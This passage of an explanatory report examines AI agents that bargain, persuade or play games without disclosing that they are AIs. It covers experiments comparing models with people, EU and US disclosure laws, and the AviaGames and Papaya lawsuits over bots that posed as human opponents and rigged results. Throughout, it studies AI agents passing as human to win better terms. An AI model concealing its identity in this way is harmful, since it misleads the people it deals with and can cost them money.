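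People's beliefs about whom the agent works for can also matter. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, people were more willing to accept the agent's unfair offers when its earnings could benefit another participant. This would raise K and make concealment less valuable. People's own offers did not become significantly more generous, which fits the group-bargaining result that describing an AI as a human's representative made little difference.

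An agent that people know is an AI may also lose opponents before bargaining starts. Fu and colleagues summarise research by Erlei and colleagues (2022) in which many people preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money. An experiment that assigns everyone an opponent doesn't measure this loss, so it may produce a C close to zero for an agent that would struggle to find opponents in an open market.

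### How well the agents bargain

C does not show whether an agent bargains better than a person. To measure skill, researchers have to give the agent and a human the same role against the same kind of opponents, and those opponents must believe that both are human. Most recent comparisons of people and language models fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had different, private values for the other colours, so trades could benefit both sides. Players took turns proposing trades, with three turns each, and could not chat. The researchers then gave groups of language models the same starting positions.

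In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off. GPT-4o achieved 62%, a negligible difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another language model, did worse. A purpose-built program achieved 74–80% across the different versions of the game.

These figures do not measure skill against people, because humans and models never traded with each other. GPT-4o often gave away more chips than it asked for, sometimes as many as five for one. It was trading with copies of itself, which readily accepted, so one copy's loss was another's gain and the group's total did not fall. A person trading with GPT-4o might have kept that gain. Both language models date from 2024, so the results for trading among models are also out of date.

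Generosity could be a wider problem for language models. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, summarises ultimatum-game experiments by Araujo and Uhlig with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The models often offered more than they needed to for the other player to accept, sometimes more than half the money. They were usually more generous towards humans than towards other models, and more selfish when the stakes were high.

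An agent that offers more than its opponents require would lose part of any gain from going undetected. If opponents would accept a 40% share from a supposed human but the agent offers 55%, it doesn't benefit from their willingness to accept less. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may have caused this habit. If so, a developer could reduce it with different training or instructions, so the result describes the models' default behavior rather than the best they could do.

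A newer test, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), does put people and a model in the same negotiation. Students at the end of a business-school negotiation course bargained with GPT-5 by chat for a share of the "pie", the total gain from reaching a deal rather than having none. In 89 sessions about the price of a property, the students got 39.7% of the pie. In 55 sessions about a job offer with several issues to settle, they got 53.8%, which is not clearly different from an even split.

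GPT-5 did better than the students at haggling over a single price, but apparently not at a negotiation where both sides could gain by trading concessions. The students had received special instruction in the second kind just before the task, which may explain some of the difference.

The price result still doesn't measure skill in the sense used here, because the students always played the seller and GPT-5 always played the buyer, which may have been the easier role. A group of human buyers facing the same sellers would have provided the missing P. The exercise also did not vary what the students believed about their opponent. If they knew it was a machine and bargained harder as a result, GPT-5 would have got an even better price from students who thought it was human.

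Chen and Huang (2026), whose results Fu and colleagues also summarise, compared negotiations between human retailers and language-model suppliers with established results for human pairs. Outcomes were similar in most conditions, but the models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. This is again some evidence of skill, but we need the size of C to work out how much.

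### Persuasion by an agent of unstated identity

Researchers have compared people and language models much more thoroughly in persuasion than in bargaining. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 typed conversations about British policy issues and charitable giving. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, who could win prizes of up to £1,000.

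The researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to an AI. They also did not ask them afterwards whether they thought they had been, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Some probably guessed, since the AI replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

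In these conditions, the AI shifted attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In the charity experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something unrelated, while professional canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage is therefore its skill minus whatever it lost by being recognised. But people may also have mistaken human persuaders for AIs. If they did so at a rate f, and the loss from being thought an AI is the same for both, the measured advantage is

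Skill − (d − f)C

When people can't tell the AI agent from human players, they suspect both equally often (d = f). Suspicion then hurts both equally, so the agent's measured advantage reflects only its skill. If people recognise the AI more often than they wrongly accuse humans (d > f), and being suspected lowers a player's payoff (C > 0), the agent's skill is greater than its measured advantage.

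One of the experiments suggests that the AI's persuasiveness did not come from passing as human. The researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to roughly the length of the debaters' messages. People then rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it changed their attitudes 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI did, and no more than debaters who had trained against the AI. Any persuasive benefit from seeming more human was smaller than the loss from writing less. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so C may be close to zero for this kind of persuasion.

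Bargaining could well be different, because a player who accepts a smaller share loses money to the machine, while a reader can learn from its argument without giving anything up. The AI's main strength in these conversations, the number of factual claims it could produce, would also help it little in a game about dividing $10.

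## What disclosure rules require and what each kind of notice does

Operators have a reason not to identify an agent if it gets better terms by passing as human. Since August 2026, the European Union has restricted operators' freedom to leave agents unidentified. American law applies mostly when a company deceives people about something they pay for, and researchers who hide agents from participants answer to ethics boards and journals.

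### The duty to inform in the European Union

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI (text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page). No notice is necessary if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances.

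The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. A games company that builds bots for its own matches is therefore a provider. A player who lets a commercial agent play for them is not a provider, but the agent's provider is required to design it to identify itself.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left that date unchanged but gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, where the duty to inform has the same wording as before. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower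 for small and medium-sized companies.

The European Commission explains how it reads the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In them, "interaction" includes an exchange of actions as well as words, so the article likely covers an opponent that never chats but whose moves respond to the player's. This is an inference, because the guidelines do not discuss AI opponents in multiplayer games.

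The case is clearer for agents that negotiate or conclude contracts, which the Commission expects to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they act for. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* objects that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas the guidelines include agents that are merely capable of it.

The article may not cover the most basic bots. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes simple rule-based programs, so a bot that only posts a score chosen by its operator may not qualify, although the distinction matters little to a player who loses money to it.

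One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a clause in the terms and conditions or a general statement that a website uses AI is not. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. An agent in a bargaining game could not lie or change the subject if a player asked, "Are you a bot?"

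### Whether an opponent is obviously an AI

The Commission's examples of an obvious AI include only one game, which is single-player. The program controls its non-player characters (NPCs), and the player knows that no other person can take part. The draft of May 2026 was broader. According to the law firm Covington, it treated AI-enabled NPCs in video games generally as potentially obvious. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, points out that the final version explicitly covers only single-player games.

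In its response to the draft, the industry association Video Games Europe (2026) asked the Commission to exclude AI-enabled video games from Article 50 entirely. It argued that players understand that a game's world and characters are simulated, and that repeated labels would spoil play and players would soon stop reading them. If disclosure was necessary, it preferred to put it in the terms of service, the credits or a settings page.

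The Commission shares the concern that people stop noticing labels, and asks for notices proportionate to the context, but it does not accept terms of service as sufficient on their own. The association's main argument also does not address the problem with opponents, because a player can know that a dragon is imaginary without knowing whether a person is controlling it.

The evidence on detection gives little support for a broad reading of the exception for "obvious" AI. The European Commission wants to limit it to cases where an average person has almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI, and says that knowing such systems exist does not mean recognising them. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, unwarned participants identified 32% of the AIs and mistook 28% of the humans for AIs. Even chess players who had been warned took full-strength Stockfish for a person in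 a quarter of its games against them.

Results from warned players also can't establish that this exception applies, because it lets a provider leave out the notice and so concerns players who haven't been warned. If a company asked testers to look for its bot and most of them found it, that would not show that ordinary players would notice it.

A high hit rate is not enough to show that AIs are obvious either. Participants in the advisor experiment recognised nearly all of the AIs, but they also took about half of the humans for AIs. A provider relying on the exception should therefore test players who have not been warned, include human opponents and report the false alarm rate. The Commission sets no numerical threshold for either rate.

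Children also play many games. The expected level of attention is lower when children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to be in the audience, so a provider cannot rely on what experienced adult players would spot. Giving the notice is the safe course for a multiplayer game open to the public.

### California's bot law and its successors

SB 1001, which California passed in 2018 and has applied since July 2019, is much narrower. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person. Using one to communicate or interact with someone in California is unlawful if three things are true:

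- the user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity
- the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication
- the aim of the deception is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote

A clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes the liability.

Most game agents fit the definition of a bot, but few meet all the law's conditions. A free game of Diplomacy involves no sale or election, so the law would not apply to an undisclosed agent there, even if it lied to other players. In a cash tournament, the entry fee could count as a purchase. A claimant would still have to show that the operator meant to deceive players about what the bot communicated, and a bot that only posts a score communicates very little.

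California's newer law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and does not require intent. If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, its operator must say that it is not. But the law exempts a bot in a video game that replies only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm. An AI opponent that discussed only alliances and troop movements could qualify for this exemption. One that ran on a general language model and chatted about anything could not, but it would count as a companion chatbot only if it could meet a player's social needs.

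Maine's 2025 law on chatbots in trade and commerce seems more likely to apply to a paid game. It bars companies from using a chatbot or other computer technology in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. No court seems to have applied it to a game opponent yet.

### Replayed games at AviaGames

The best-documented disputes over undisclosed opponents did not rest on these laws. They began when the American company Skillz sued two competitors, AviaGames and Papaya Gaming. Skillz runs a platform where people pay to compete for cash in simple mobile games. Not all the bots in these cases were AI agents that chose their own moves, but the question of what a player may assume about an opponent is the same.

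The case against AviaGames began in 2021 as a patent dispute. Skillz then obtained internal correspondence in which, it claimed, managers discussed using bots. CTech's *Is your solitaire opponent actually a bot?* reports that the managers called the bots "guides" and "cucumbers" in material submitted to the court. In August 2023, the court reopened the exchange of evidence to investigate.

AviaGames withheld more than 1,000 documents under attorney-client privilege, which does not apply when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. AviaGames Inc*, Judge Beth Labson Freeman (2023) upheld most of an order to hand over 88 of the documents, excluding 21 that dealt with matters such as legal fees. She found enough evidence that AviaGames had misrepresented its games to banks and players to apply the exception for crime or fraud.

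AviaGames conceded at a hearing that it kept the winnings when a user lost to a recording of an earlier game. Freeman considered it reasonable to infer that users who relied on the company's statements lost money to bots.

Such a recording is difficult to detect. If a person played the original game, every move in it is human, so even close attention to style would not reveal that it is a recording. The player would falsely believe that somebody was competing at that moment and had money at risk.

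Players who asked whether they were facing bots were unlikely to find out. King & Spalding's *Litigators of the Week*, an account by Skillz's lawyers, says that several AviaGames witnesses, including co-founder Vickie Chen, swore that the company did not use bots in cash games. Chen later invoked her right not to incriminate herself, but withdrew that invocation shortly before the trial. GamesBeat's *Feds seek info on allegations AviaGames uses bots to scam humans* reported that, according to Skillz, a federal grand jury was also seeking information.

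Skillz won about $42 million from AviaGames for infringing its intellectual property, and the companies later settled for $80 million, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud*. Neither result decided whether AviaGames had defrauded its players. GamesBeat's *Players sue AviaGames for racketeering for disguising bots as humans* describes a class action brought by a group of players, but the outcome does not seem to have received much coverage.

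### Predetermined results at Papaya

Skillz sued Papaya for false advertising in March 2024. Papaya had advertised its games, including Solitaire Cash and Bubble Cash, as fair contests of skill between "players" and "individuals". In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd et al*, Judge Denise Cote (2025) recorded as undisputed that Papaya had used bots from 2019 until at least November 2023.

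Papaya used two kinds of bots. "Liquidity bots" filled empty places so that a tournament could finish sooner. In sessions with "tailored bots", every opponent was a bot, and Papaya controlled their scores so that the one human finished at a rank the company had chosen in advance. Mondaq's *Skill-Based Gaming Companies Face Growing False Advertising Scrutiny* describes internal documents showing that Papaya put successful players in sessions they would lose, and gave players who had lost too often guaranteed wins so that they would keep paying to play.

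Some players suspected that Papaya was using bots. Between 2021 and 2023, Papaya told complaining customers more than 200 times that it did not use them. It closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicion. A co-founder said one of them "smells like trouble". Papaya also had a policy of removing posts about bots from its Facebook group.

These complaints show that a count of spontaneous suspicions can be misleading. Papaya had roughly 11 million human players, or about 50,000 for every recorded denial, but more players may have noticed than this ratio suggests. Many suspicious players may have left, and the company was deleting the posts that could have shown the others they were not alone. Even players who were right could not prove it until a competitor's lawyers obtained the documents.

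Papaya argued that it had never expressly advertised its games as free of bots. Cote replied that the issue was what a reasonable consumer would understand, and that words such as "individuals" over 18 could imply human opponents. Papaya also argued that it earned less from sessions with bots, because bots pay no entry fee, and that its human players received more prize money overall as a result. Cote left these disputes to a jury. Papaya had made similar accusations about Skillz's statements on bots, but Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya's Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025) reports that they failed because Papaya had not shown any injury.

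In April 2026, the jury awarded Skillz $420 million (Bloomberg Law, *Skillz's $420 Million Jury Verdict Sends Signal*, 2026). On 28 July, Cote entered a judgment that instead awarded Skillz $719 million of Papaya's profits, plus $10.1 million in legal fees (Regulatory Oversight, *When Skill-Based Isn't*, 2026). Papaya conceded that it could not pay and sought bankruptcy protection in the United States (O'Connor, *Papaya Files Concedes It Can't Pay $719M Judgment*, 2026). In October, a bankruptcy court barred Papaya from moving money out of its American accounts (Mobilegamer.biz, *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US*, 2026).

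### What the players lost

The money goes to Skillz, a competitor that had lost business, not to the people who played against bots. No court seems to have calculated what those people lost. The closest figure to an estimate is in Skillz's account of the trial evidence, in GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*. By that account, Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes between 2021 and 2024, and its bots "won" about $4.7 billion, or 70%. There were more than 13 million bot participants, and they outnumbered the humans.

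A hypothetical tournament shows why the $4.7 billion is not the amount players lost. The tournament has ten places at $1 each and $8 in advertised prizes. If ten people enter, they pay $10, receive $8 and lose an average of 20 cents each. If three people enter and bots fill the other seven places, the people pay $3. If the bots "win" 70% of the prizes, the people receive $2.40 and again lose an average of 20 cents each.

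The prizes advertised in the second tournament were mostly fictitious, but the average loss was the same. Players' real losses depend on what they paid in, what they got back, and how much less they would have paid if they had known. Tailored sessions also moved money between players, because a skilled player who should have won could be made to lose, and an average would not show that harm.

The Papaya case does not make bots unlawful in games of skill. According to Mondaq's analysis, a bot that plays consistently and loses to better play is just another opponent. Papaya's liability came from its advertising. A notice would have corrected players' belief that they faced humans, but players also needed to know that the company was choosing the results.

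### Rules for hiding agents in research

Researchers usually conceal an agent because they want to know how people behave when they think it is human. The AI Act allows this by excluding systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The exclusion ends if the system also serves another purpose. A games company that secretly tested a commercial bot on paying customers could not rely on it, even if the company called the test an experiment.

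The exclusion does not change researchers' ethical obligations. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Psychologists must explain the deception to participants as early as they can, preferably as soon as their participation ends, and let them withdraw their data. They may not use deception in research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

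American federal rules on research with human participants exempt some harmless experiments with adults from the usual requirements, and give playing an online game as an example. But an experiment that misleads participants is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be kept unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it. Someone who signs up for a laboratory study can easily agree to this, but members of an online league who came to play their usual opponents have not, so an ethics board has to decide whether the researchers may go ahead without full consent.

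Experimental economists have a stricter norm against deception, and journals in the field often refuse papers whose researchers lied to participants. This is partly because participants who come to expect lies may doubt the rules and payments that an honest experimenter describes. The false labels used by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues would break this norm, and so would the Facebook team's claim to participants that they were bargaining with other humans.

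Many economists distinguish a lie from an omission. An experimenter who tells a person facing GPT-5 that they are playing "another participant" has said something false, but one who uses "your partner" for everyone has not. Participants who aren't told about the AI may still take "your partner" to mean a human, so the distinction protects the experimenter's reputation for accuracy better than it protects them.

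Debriefing is also harder in a group game than in a study of one person. If a player withdraws their messages, the replies to them lose their context. Debriefed players also know what to expect next time, as do any friends they tell, so researchers can hide an agent from the same community only a few times before the players are forewarned.

### Four ways to handle notice

Game companies and researchers can choose among four basic arrangements, or combine them.

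| Arrangement | What players can do | Cost to the agent or experiment | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Judge by clues they may not look for | None until someone finds out | Players |
| General notice that AIs may be present | Stay away, ask questions, set traps | Players become suspicious | Human players whom others take for AIs |
| Label on each AI | Choose and adjust to each opponent | The whole gain from concealment | The agent's operator |
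| Disclosure after play | Complain, withdraw data, avoid the next game | Later games lose their blinding | Players, until the game is over |

If one opponent in ten is an AI, the odd message from the first section, which an AI is three times as likely to send as a human, raises the chance that the sender is an AI from 10% to 25%. Without a notice, a player who thinks AI opponents are rare will dismiss the message, and only the operator could have corrected that belief.

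A general notice corrects players' beliefs about how many opponents are AIs if it gives the true share. If it states only that AIs "may" be present, a player who takes this to mean half of all opponents will be far too suspicious. The notice also exposes human players to suspicion. If players judged as poorly as those in Yan and colleagues' group chats, 89% of the opponents they took for AIs would be people, so any penalty they imposed on suspected AIs would fall mostly on humans.

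A label on each AI removes these errors, but the agent loses the advantage it had from passing as human. Players who see the label can refuse the match, bargain harder or look for known weaknesses. They can also relax against unlabelled opponents, which creates a new danger if some operators leave the label off. If nine in ten AIs carry a label, only about 1% of unlabelled opponents are AIs, and seeing the odd message raises that chance to just 3%. An unlabelled AI can therefore fool a player who trusts the labels as easily as one who never had a notice, so labels are of little use without enforcement.

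Disclosure after play comes too late to affect any decision in the game, but it still lets players learn what they misread, and it can undo some harm. For example, an experimenter can delete a participant's data, and a company can refund an entry fee. But players cannot recover the time they spent or take back anything personal they told an opponent. The operator also controls when disclosure happens, because players who do not know that an agent was present cannot ask to be told.

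Opt-in consent and blinding can work well together. AlphaStar's opponents in StarCraft II, for example, had opted in without knowing which matches it would play. Such players accept the risk themselves, and the experimenter keeps most of the blinding. But because they have been warned and have volunteered, they may behave differently from other players. A commercial operator in the EU should not expect this kind of opt-in to be enough, given the Commission's objection to general notices.

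### Arguments for mandatory labels

The argument from consent depends on what players think they are agreeing to. Someone who joins a game to meet people may give an opponent several hours, sympathy and personal details. If the opponent is a program, that player has not received what they came for, even if the game was good. Online players routinely accept opponents whose age, name and intentions they don't know, and defenders of concealment can cite this in reply. But accepting an anonymous person does not mean accepting a program, particularly where the operator's wording suggests that opponents are human.

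In bargaining, the concern is that a hidden agent benefits from goodwill that people intend for each other. A label would let people decide whether a machine deserves the same terms as a person. Negotiators don't have to reveal everything that would weaken their position, and both sides expect each other to keep private the lowest price they would accept. The case for hiding an agent's identity is weaker, since few people expect to have to work out whether the other side is human.

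The case for labeling bots is strongest when players risk money against the company that runs the game. That company knows who the bots are, can control how they play and may keep what they win. A label does not prevent rigging, as the tailored sessions show, and dishonest operators may leave it off. But with an honest label on every opponent in a tailored session, the player would have known at once that no other people were in the tournament, and the 200 denials would have been pointless.

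### Arguments for allowing concealment

Researchers have a good reason to conceal AI players, within limits, because they cannot measure the gain from concealment if they tell everyone which opponents are AIs. A labelling rule is supposed to remove that gain. Critics can answer that scientific value does not entitle researchers to other people's time. For a short game with small stakes, researchers seem to meet most of that objection if players agree beforehand that they may be deceived and are debriefed promptly. Those steps would not justify hiding an AI from people who are risking their own savings.

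Concealed bots can also make games more enjoyable by filling empty seats, shortening waiting times and giving beginners opponents they can beat. Papaya's documents cite filling seats as a reason for its liquidity bots. Labelled bots would have the same practical benefits, because they fill seats just as quickly. Players would lose only the pleasure of believing they had beaten a person. Some may value that, but some of Papaya's customers asked the company to close their accounts when they suspected they were playing against bots.

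Lost cooperation is a stronger argument against disclosure. People cooperated less with S++ when they knew it was a bot, so an accurate label could leave both sides worse off. If their reluctance is mere prejudice, a labelling rule lets them act on it. But people who could chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated readily while knowing it was an AI, so a good agent may be able to win cooperation openly. Concealment also undermines the trust it depends on, because players who learn that some of their partners were machines have reason to doubt the human ones too.
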